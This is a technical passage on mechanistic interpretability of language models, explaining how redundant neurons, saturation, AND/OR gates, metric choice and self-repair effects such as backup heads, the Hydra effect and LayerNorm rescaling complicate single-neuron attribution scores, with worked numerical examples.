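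The highest-scoring neuron in the "Say a capital" group is in layer 23. When the researchers varied only this neuron's activation, between zero and twice its normal value, the top answer switched from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. So even when several neurons promote the same kind of answer, the model may depend heavily on one of them.

### Grouping by cause and effect

Picking groups by hand doesn't work for hundreds of neurons, and different people may pick different groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping. It describes each neuron on each prompt with two lists of numbers. The first records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits. Both lists come from gradients through the whole model, so they include indirect effects.

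For two neurons on one prompt, let *P* be the cosine between their input lists and *Q* the cosine between their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity is

2 × *P* × *Q* / (*P* + *Q*)

averaged over all prompts where both neurons are in the circuit. This is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both numbers are high. Two neurons with *P* = 0.9 and *Q* = 0 would get 0.45 from an ordinary average but get 0 here. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, and the researcher chooses how many groups there should be.

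In the landmark example, A (Eiffel Tower) and C (Paris monuments) would be similar, because the same words activate them and they raise the same answer. A and B (Louvre) would have a similarity of zero because they are never active on the same prompt, even though their write vectors are nearly identical. This is mostly an advantage for studying redundancy, since neurons that are never active together can't both be supplying the same answer. A and B could still end up in one group if C is similar to both.

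Arora and colleagues ran the method on the capitals questions. With 64 groups, it almost never put neurons with completely opposite effects in the same group, while standard clustering methods did so for 10% to 23% of the pairs within a group. But the groups were not sharply distinct, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well groups are separated.

The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Setting most of the groups to zero, one at a time, barely changed its top answers. Without a group for the first token of capital cities, however, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Without a group for Dallas and Texas, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. The many groups with little effect may be unimportant, or other groups may compensate when one is set to zero.

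When researchers already know which property to look for, they can use labelled examples instead of clustering. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this for addition problems, identifying neurons that contribute more when the sum ends in a certain digit. For sums ending in 5, it found four such neurons, in layers 21, 24, 28 and 31. All four push towards the same property of the answer on the same prompts.

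### Graphs of learned features

Many researchers trace circuits through learned features instead of neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, separate networks that learn to reproduce the output of MLP layers with only a few features active at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

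From these features they build an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and "error nodes" that stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The weight of the connection from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*. The number *w*ₛₜ adds up every linear path from what *s* writes to what *t* reads, through the residual stream and through attention heads with their attention weights frozen. Because normalisation is frozen too, the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming connections.

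The graphs are too large to read in full. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains, but it may still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Analysts therefore merge features that seem to do the same thing into one "supernode". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is software that lets users do this by hand and label each supernode.

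A language model can also do the merging. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a model groups features using their descriptions. This produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, on 97 of 100 two-step prompts about capitals. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* instead groups features by how they respond to extra test prompts, using thresholds set by rule of thumb.

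The training objective suggests that learned features partly merge redundant neurons into one unit and partly split them up again. Ameisen and colleagues penalise the transcoder for each active feature, and the penalty levels off as the feature's activation grows. One strong feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than three moderate ones, which favours merging neurons that fire together, such as A, C and D on the Eiffel Tower prompt. A cross-layer feature could even merge neurons from different layers. But two features that are each active on a different prompt incur no more penalty than one feature that is active on both prompts. With millions of features available, the transcoder can learn one for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Louvre, and neuron C would contribute to both.

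The evidence fits this mixed answer. Analysts still use supernodes, which they would need less if every group of similar neurons had become one feature. On the agreement task, the circuits of autoencoder features found with RelP were about the same size as the neuron circuits, but they should have been much smaller if the features had merged many neurons. However, those autoencoders worked on one layer at a time, so they couldn't merge neurons from different layers.

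Removing a merged feature removes the contributions of several neurons at once, so the effect may be large even if each neuron's effect is small. Researchers can't tell from this effect how many neurons were involved. Redundancy among features also doesn't imply redundancy among neurons, because the transcoder may reach the same output in a different way from the model. When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, it matched the model's most likely next token only half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

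### Neurons that act through normalisation

Some neurons affect the output without writing towards any answer. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which have unusually long write vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and these neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions.

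Their output still makes the stream longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. If such a neuron raises the divisor from 1 to 1.5 in the landmark example, the margin between "Paris" and "London" falls from 1.5 to 1.0. "Paris" is still the model's answer, but it is now only 2.7 times as likely as "London".

To confirm this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, some of which kept only a small fraction of their effect. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

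Direct logit attribution gives entropy neurons scores near zero. RelP and attribution graphs can't measure their effect either, because both freeze the normalization divisor. A researcher who only wants to know which neurons could flip the answer can mostly ignore entropy neurons, but one who measures redundancy by changes in the margin or in probabilities needs to find them with ablations.

### Outputs that later layers erase

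Direct logit attribution can also overstate a neuron's importance. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 adds 1.2 to the margin, and a neuron in layer 12 reads what it wrote and subtracts 1.2. Their scores are 1.2 and −1.2, so the first neuron looks as important as neuron A. But removing it doesn't change the margin, because the second neuron then has nothing to subtract. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose read and write vectors point in nearly opposite directions, as one would expect of a neuron that erases what it reads. RelP handles this example correctly because it includes the later neuron's response in the early neuron's score.

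### Groups that depend on labels

When a person or a language model groups neurons by their descriptions, the groups can only be as accurate as those descriptions. The descriptions usually come from the text around a neuron's strongest activations and from its direct effect on the logits. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that the layer-0 neuron with the largest contribution to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time, so describing only what it does at its own position would leave out its main effect.

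They also asked an expert to label groups of neurons for the Dallas question, and measured how well a language model could predict each group's actual behaviour from the label. The expert and an automatic labeller did about equally well at describing what activates a group, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The expert did worse at describing what a group writes, which someone looking for convergent neurons needs to know, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.81 for the automatic labeller.

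Automatic descriptions can also be badly wrong. In the addition experiments, one neuron in layer 28 consistently contributed to sums ending in 7. Its score was higher for a random sum ending in 7 than for a random other sum 99% of the time. Its description was about the format of years in texts on US presidents and history. The example years, 2017 and 1797, both end in 7, but an analyst grouping neurons by topic would probably have put this one with dates.

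## Why a score for a single neuron misleads

Researchers usually score each candidate neuron and treat those with the highest scores as the ones that matter. When neurons are redundant, the result depends heavily on the scoring method. Two methods can give the same neuron in the same model scores of zero and 1.2, and both scores can be correct because they measure different things.

### Removing one neuron at a time

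In the landmark example, neurons A (Eiffel Tower), C (Paris monuments) and D (French culture) add 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 to the margin of "Paris" over "London", and the rest of the model subtracts 1.5. Neuron B (Louvre) is inactive.

| Neurons removed | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Paris |
| A | 0.3 | Paris |
| C | 0.5 | Paris |
| D | 0.7 | Paris |
| A and C | −0.7 | London |
| A and D | −0.5 | London |
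| C and D | −0.3 | London |
| A, C and D | −1.5 | London |

Removing any one neuron leaves the answer unchanged, but removing any two of A, C and D changes it. If a researcher scores each neuron by whether removing it alone changes the answer, A, C and D all get zero. B, which is irrelevant to the answer, also gets zero, so this score can't separate redundant neurons from irrelevant ones.

A score based on the margin gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. These scores can be added, so the researcher can predict that losing A and C would reduce the margin by 2.2 and flip the answer. But this works only because each neuron's contribution here is independent of the others.

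### When a later component saturates

Now suppose that the three neurons write to a later component instead of directly to the output. This component adds up their contributions and passes on the sum, but never more than 1.5. If the rest of the model contributes nothing, then

margin = min(A + C + D, 1.5)

The sum is 3.0, so the margin is 1.5, as before. Removing A lowers the sum to 1.8, which is still above the cap, so the margin doesn't change. The same is true of C and D. Every single-removal score is now zero, even though it is based on the margin. The gradient is also zero, but removing all three neurons lowers the margin by the full 1.5.

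Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path, avoids this failure. As the three activations rise together from zero, the gradient is 1 until their sum reaches 1.5, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. The average gradient is one half, so A, C and D get scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.5. These scores are shares of a joint effect and don't predict what happens when a single neuron is removed. Removing A would leave the output unchanged, even though its score is 0.6.

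### Shapley values

Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it, called the Shapley value. To apply it to neurons, imagine removing all of them and then restoring them one at a time, noting how much the margin rises with each. A neuron's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In the saturating example, there are six orders:

| Order of restoring | Rise from A | Rise from C | Rise from D |
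|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A, D, C | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, A, D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C, D, A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D, A, C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D, C, A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) uses an equivalent formula that runs over sets instead of orders. For *n* neurons, the value of neuron *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / *N*(*S*)

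where the sum covers every set *S* of the other neurons, *V* is the quantity of interest with only those neurons present, and *N*(*S*) is the number of sets of the same size as *S* that leave out *i*. For A this gives 1/3 × [1.2 + (0.5 + 0.7)/2 + 0] = 0.6.

The formula has some useful properties. A neuron that never changes *V* gets zero, and two neurons that always make the same difference get equal values. If *V* is the sum of two quantities, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those two quantities. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the values also add up to the total being divided.

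Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here only because of the example's numbers. With a cap of 1.8 instead of 1.5, integrated gradients gives 0.72, 0.60 and 0.48, while the Shapley values are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50.

Shapley values also depend on the choice of *V*. Suppose *V* is 1 if the model answers "Paris" and 0 otherwise. In the original example, without the cap, the model needs any two of the three neurons to answer "Paris", so restoring the second neuron changes *V* from 0 to 1, and that neuron gets all the credit. Each neuron comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3, even though A adds 1.5 times as much to the margin as D. These values are still more informative than the zeros from single removals.

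The main obstacle is the number of sets to test. Twelve neurons give 4,096 sets, which is manageable. A circuit of 200 neurons, like the one for subject-verb agreement, gives more than 10⁶⁰, so a researcher could only sample some of the orders.

### OR gates and AND gates

In logic, an OR gate is on if at least one of its inputs is on, and an AND gate is on only if all of them are. A, C and D can act as either, depending on how strongly the rest of the model pushes towards "London":

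| Rest of the model | Margin with all three | Neurons needed for "Paris" | Smallest removal that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | any one (OR gate) | all three |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | any two | any two |
| −2.5 | 0.5 | all three (AND gate) | any one |

The OR gate is the extreme case of redundancy, since a researcher could remove two of the three neurons and still see the same answer. With the AND gate, removing any one neuron flips the answer, so single removals exaggerate each neuron's role by making it seem responsible for the whole answer. Shapley values based on the answer are 1/3 in all three rows, so they don't distinguish an OR gate from an AND gate.

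Heimersheim and Nanda recommend thinking in terms of AND and OR gates when choosing the direction of a patching experiment. "Noising" copies activations from a different prompt into the normal run and tests whether the model needs the originals. "Denoising" copies normal activations into the run on that prompt and tests whether they are enough to restore the answer. Noising one component at a time finds every input to an AND gate but none to an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite.

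Suppose the other prompt is about Big Ben, with A, C and D inactive and the rest of the model pushing as before. When that push is −0.5, restoring any one neuron produces "Paris", so denoising finds all three. When it is −1.5, neither removing nor restoring a single neuron changes the answer, because removing one leaves a margin of at least 0.3 and restoring one brings it to at most −0.3. Only an experiment on pairs of neurons would reveal their effect on the answer.

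Google DeepMind used a simple test for gates when studying how neurons combine the two words of an athlete's name. It also works for two neurons and any measure of the output:

excess = (both present) − (only the first) − (only the second) + (neither)

The excess is 0 if the two effects add up, 1 for an AND gate and −1 for an OR gate. In the original landmark example, if "Paris" counts as 1 and "London" as 0, the excess for A and C with D active is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, an OR gate. With D removed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, an AND gate. The relation between two neurons can therefore change when a third becomes inactive. The excess for the margin is zero in both cases.

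In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for gates in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They studied connections between attention heads and MLP layers, not neurons. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if only a noising search found it, an OR gate if only a denoising search found it, and an "ADDER" gate, where contributions add up, if both did.

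Removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed the output. The sorting method nearly guarantees this result, because a noising search would have found a connection whose removal did much damage. A comparison with an earlier study of the same task is more informative. The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected if those components are interchangeable. Connections into an AND gate typically came from components with different functions.

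Chen and colleagues also explain why searches that test one connection at a time give unstable results. Such a search drops the first input it tests to an OR gate, because removing it does no harm, and keeps the last one, because by then the model depends on it. The order of testing therefore determines which input appears in the final circuit. A search based on gradients can miss all of the gate's inputs.

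### The trouble with top-*k* lists

Researchers often keep the *k* highest-scoring neurons, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does for its circuits. This can go wrong even if every score is accurate.

Suppose that ten neurons each add 0.3 to the margin and an eleventh adds 1.0. The eleventh ranks first by individual score, but the other ten together add three times as much. Someone who reads only the top of the ranking would conclude that the model relies mainly on one neuron, when that neuron supplies a quarter of the total. The top five neurons together supply 2.2 of the total 4.0.

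The ranking also depends on how the model divides a computation among neurons. Splitting the eleventh neuron into two, each with the same read vector and half the write vector, would leave the model's output unchanged on every prompt, but each half would score only 0.5. Splitting it into four would give each part a score of 0.25, below the other ten neurons. This makes it risky to compare single-neuron scores between models of different sizes, such as the scores for French-responding neurons in the Pythia models.

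Testing the selected neurons as a group catches many of these mistakes. If the circuit contains only the eleventh neuron, its faithfulness is 0.25 and its completeness is 0.75, when they should be close to 1 and 0. In the saturating example, faithfulness alone would not reveal the mistake. A and C can supply the full 1.5 without D, so their faithfulness is 1. But D still supplies 0.8 when A and C are removed, so their completeness is 0.53.

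Some models rely heavily on very few neurons. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. A top-*k* list would be a good guide to such a model, although it would still leave out nearly half of the effect.

### Soft and hard metrics

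Accuracy is a "hard" metric, which changes only when the output crosses a threshold. The margin, the probability of the right answer and the loss are "soft" metrics, which also register smaller changes. When many components contribute to one answer, a hard metric can miss most of them. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it can also attribute the whole effect to the one component that happens to push the model over the threshold. In the landmark example, if D has already been removed, removing C flips the answer and C looks decisive.

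When Google DeepMind cut the connections between the MLP layers that look up athletes' sports, loss changed much more than accuracy did. Soft metrics such as loss can also show the effect of changing a single neuron. In the same model, one neuron fires more on baseball players than on other athletes. When the researchers set it to its average activation, the loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. This is like the probability of the correct answer falling from 85% to 75%, which would usually leave the answer unchanged.

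But soft metrics can give conflicting results, because a neuron's effect on a probability depends on how confident the model already is. In the landmark example, removing A lowers the probability of "Paris" from 82% to 57% if "Paris" and "London" are the only options. If the rest of the model added 2.5 instead of subtracting 1.5, removing A would lower the probability by less than one percentage point, although A would still contribute 1.2 to the margin.

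Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several metrics for a patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium with a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15, where its logit overtook the others. Its probability jumped around layer 17, although the logit margin rose only modestly there. A researcher might therefore name a different layer as where the model finds the answer, depending on the metric.

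Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar discrepancy when comparing token positions. They patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts, and compared the effects at the last and middle tokens of the subject. The effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by the margin.

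Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the answer. GPT-2 Small has an attention head that lowers the score of the correct name in sentences such as the one about John and Mary. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the probability of this name was only 0.03 before they patched the head, so patching could not lower it by more than 0.03. The measured drop was 0.022, too small to pass their test for an important head. They did detect the head when they used the margin, which has no lower limit.

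The measured effect of a group can also exceed the sum of its members' separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once, the peak effect on the probability was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest that the layers may work together, or that patching them all blocks corrupted information that would otherwise pass between them.

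Some of the excess could come from the metric. Suppose A, C and D start inactive and the rest of the model contributes −4 to the margin. Restoring them one at a time raises the probability of "Paris" by 3.9, 2.9 and 2.1 percentage points, a total of about 9. Restoring all three together raises it by 25 points, even though their contributions to the margin just add. The metric can't explain all of the excess in GPT-2 XL, because the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects across the metrics that Zhang and Nanda tried.

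For these reasons, both papers recommend the margin as the default. However, the margin can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. In a run that strongly favours "London", a patch that only damages the model can bring the two logits closer together, which can look like evidence for "Paris". Checking each logit separately shows which one changed.

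### The replacement value

The replacement value affects D's score, as it did for the capital-city neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. D responds to French culture, so suppose its activation is 4.0 on both the Eiffel Tower and Louvre prompts. Replacing the Eiffel Tower activation with the Louvre one changes nothing, so D scores zero. If the replacement is instead an activation of 0 from a Big Ben prompt, D scores 0.8. The first comparison tests whether D distinguishes one Paris landmark from another, and the second tests whether it distinguishes Paris from London.

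Ahmad and colleagues place all such replacements on one scale, which they call a dose. At a dose of 1, the neuron has its normal activation, and at −1 it has its activation on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 3 on the Big Ben prompt. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a dose of 0 is an activation of 3.5, and each unit of dose changes the activation by 0.5. Setting the activation to zero is therefore a dose of −7.

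That changes the activation by 4 units, but only 1 of them depends on the landmark. If the output responds in proportion, three quarters of the measured effect is unrelated to Paris. The output may not respond in proportion when the activation is so far outside its normal range.

### Effects that cancel

Gradient estimates can fail even if nothing is saturated. Suppose A adds 1.2 to the margin directly, but a later neuron takes A's output as input and subtracts 1.0. Removing A therefore lowers the margin by only 0.2. A gradient estimate may be right about the direct effect but wrong about the later neuron, whose response is nonlinear. If the estimate of that response is −1.2 instead of −1.0, an error of only 20%, A's score is zero.

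In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe this problem and propose a remedy called GradDrop. GradDrop recalculates every neuron's score once per layer, each time blocking the part of the gradient that passes through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the scores. Blocking the layer with the later neuron gives A a score of 1.2, so A's average can't be zero.

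In a test on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts that asked for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that the ordinary estimate had placed far too low. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which suggests that indirect routes cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its low rank must have had a different cause, perhaps cancellation between indirect routes.

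Averaging over many prompts makes this kind of error less common, because effects that cancel on one prompt usually don't cancel on the next. But averaging gives specialised neurons low scores, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge. If A fires on one prompt in a hundred and adds 1.2 there, its average contribution is 0.012. If D adds 0.1 on half of the prompts, its average is 0.05, so it ranks above A.

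### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers have long discussed a general version of this problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of ablation to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. In its simplest form, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

In a standard counterexample to the counterfactual test, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the test, the breaking depends on neither rock. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined.

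The answer "Paris" has the same problem in the landmark example. The model would still have given it without any one of A, C or D, so the answer doesn't depend on any single one. The analogy is exact when the rest of the model contributes −0.5, because each neuron is then enough alone. At −1.5 the model needs two neurons, as if it took two rocks to break the bottle and three children had each thrown one.

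Neural networks work with continuous quantities, so removing a partial cause can leave a measurable trace, as when removing A lowers the margin by 1.2. But Mueller points out that several causes can each bring a later component to nearly the same value, as in the saturating example, so that removing one of them leaves little or no trace. Researchers also tend to turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no judgements by keeping only components above some threshold. With a threshold of 1.1, a researcher would keep only A, but A alone gives a margin of −0.3, and the model would answer "London".

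Mueller also rejects the idea that a faster search justifies missing a few components. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds. Mueller recommends activating neurons where they are normally silent, as well as removing them where they are active, and counting a neuron as a cause if either intervention has an effect. This works well in the saturating example, because activating A, C or D alone raises the margin from zero by 1.2, 1.0 or 0.8 respectively.

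It is less clear how often language models have this problem. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that causes in neural networks usually add up, which makes each one detectable. Later measurements mostly fit this view. Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than OR or AND gates. Yavuz found that groups of neurons in three small models had about 80% of the effect expected from their single-neuron scores, so there was only a little saturation.

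If that holds more widely, overdetermination mostly affects answers and affects margins much less. Researchers who measure margins should then find most of the neurons involved, while those who only check whether the answer changes could miss nearly all of them.

### What each score is good for

To find out which combinations of neurons a model can do without, a researcher has to remove combinations. Scores for single neurons are still useful for narrower questions:

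| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Direct contribution | How much does this neuron add to the margin before later layers respond? |
| Change in the answer after removal | With every other neuron in place, does the model need this one to give this answer? |
| Change in the margin after removal | With every other neuron in place, how much of the margin depends on this one? |
| Change in the margin after restoring it alone | How much can this neuron do without the others? |
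| Gradient | How quickly does the margin respond to a slight change in this neuron? |
| Integrated gradients | If all the neurons rise together from a baseline, what is this one's share of the total change? |
| Shapley value | How much does this neuron add on average, over every order of restoring the neurons? |

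## Telling redundancy from repair after damage

If a researcher removes neuron A (Eiffel Tower) and the model still answers "Paris", either the other neurons were already supplying enough support for that answer, or later components changed in response and made up part of the loss. The answer is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to compare how much A was adding to the margin with how far the margin falls without it.

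### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take two definitions from the theory of causal inference. The total effect of removing a component is the change in the output when everything after it is free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the intact run. Any gap between the two comes from later parts of the model:

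response = total effect − direct effect

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair as the actual change in the right token's logit when they remove an attention head, minus the change expected from losing that head's own contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

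In the landmark example, A adds 1.2 to a margin of 1.5. Suppose a later neuron E contributes nothing while A is active and 0.8 once A is gone:

| | Margin without A | Total effect | Direct effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later neuron responds | 0.3 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| E responds | 1.1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

Researchers can find which component responded by freezing activations. If they remove A but hold E at its activation from the intact run, the margin falls to 0.3, so E must have supplied the missing 0.8. The model would still answer "Paris" with a margin of 0.3, because C (Paris monuments) and D (French culture) are redundant with A whether or not E responds. A model can therefore have both redundancy and repair on the same prompt.

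The comparison misses some cases. If A acts only through a later component that has saturated, A's direct and total effects on the answer are both zero, and so is the measured repair. Later components that relied on A's output may also do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. If E adds 0.8 and another neuron loses 0.3 through breakage, the formula gives only the net change of 0.5.

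### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first came across self-repair in attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary something and the model has to supply her name. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average margin of 3.56. Three "name mover" heads performed much of the final step by attending to "Mary" and copying it to the output.

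The researchers replaced the outputs of the three heads they had found with averages from sentences about unrelated names, to check whether they had missed any. The margin fell by only 5%. They then searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect on the answer, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

In the intact model, four of these eight heads resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name, "John". Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads also move names in undamaged models on other kinds of text, so acting as backups on this task doesn't seem to be their only function.

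Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the model at each step. A model trained this way would benefit from having backups for those parts.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested this guess on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer in turn at the final token, using activations from 15 other prompts, and recorded the logit of the model's preferred answer.

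The researchers expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention layer at depth 18 made the attention layer at depth 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it might still encourage it.

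The repair was incomplete. It was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, and even then later layers restored only about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer accounted for 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated.

Much of this compensation came from weaker suppression rather than a new source of support. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. By layer 23, these MLP layers accounted for almost all of the response.

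McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why this matters. Let a component output *x*, let *x* equal *u* in the intact model, and let a later component add *f*:

*y* = *x* + *f*

If *f* = −*x*, the later component cancels *x*, and *y* is always 0. If *f* is 0 while *x* is intact and *u* after *x* is set to zero, the later component replaces *x*, and *y* is always *u*. In both models, removing *x* leaves *y* unchanged and raises the later component's contribution by *u*. The self-repair formula therefore gives the same result for a component that stops subtracting from the answer and one that starts adding to it.

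### Components that oppose the answer

GPT-2 small has a well-studied example of such opposition. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the correct name's logit, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them does. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

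It also produces self-repair automatically, because once the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly and the head has less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two opposing heads supplied 39% of the total rise in contributions across all later heads.

The backup heads, by contrast, copy names and attend less to a name when the name movers are already predicting it. In one test, the researchers removed only the part of the name movers' signal to later heads that points along the token vector of the correct name. Most backup heads hardly responded, so they must detect the name movers' output from some other part of the signal.

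### LayerNorm and anti-erasure neurons

These studies covered narrow tasks or whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some models. For each head, they measured repair on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layers after them.

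The explanation for that last layer is LayerNorm, the final rescaling step. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the one after it, and nothing else responds, then

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

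Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the formula gives a repair of 0.29 even though no later neuron or head changed its output. This problem affects margins less. In the landmark example, the same rescaling would raise the margin without A only from 0.3 to 0.306.

The type of ablation also affected how often the divisor shrank. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of tokens when Rushing and Nanda resampled the head's output, on 99% when they replaced the output with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Across models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because the ratio was unstable and they had to cap it between 0 and 100% on each token.

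They traced another part of the repair to single neurons that partly erase what an earlier component writes. Removing that component also removes the erasure, an effect they call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron in the last layer that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

The most helpful of these neurons varied between tokens, so a researcher could not list them once and freeze them in every later experiment. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss, so Rushing and Nanda doubted that it had a single explanation.

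They also speculate that repair might occur because each layer corrects whatever error remains in a draft of the answer held in the residual stream, so a later head would do a job that an earlier one had left undone. In support, they report that backup heads start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

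### Treating every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler account, in which later components respond in proportion to a signal that they were already reading. To test it, they needed to vary the signal gradually instead of deleting it. On their dose scale (1 for a neuron's normal activation, −1 for its activation on the opposite prompt), setting the activation to *v* gives a dose of

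*λ* = 2 × (*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *m* is the average of the two activations and Δ is the activation on the other prompt minus the normal one. At a dose of 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two prompts. If its activations are 4 and 2, then *m* = 3 and Δ = −2, and setting it to zero is a dose of −3.

The researchers applied doses to the one or two "core" neurons that carry over half of the true-or-false verdict in each of their four models. At each dose, they gave a later component the activation it would have on the opposite prompt, with the core neurons shifted to match, and measured how much of the correct verdict's margin this removed. The result is the component's contribution at that dose, and they propose that it follows a straight line:

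contribution = *own* + *γ* × *λ*

Here *own* is the contribution at a dose of 0. If the slope *γ* is negative, the component contributes more as the core signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If *γ* is positive, it passes the signal on, and they call it a relay.

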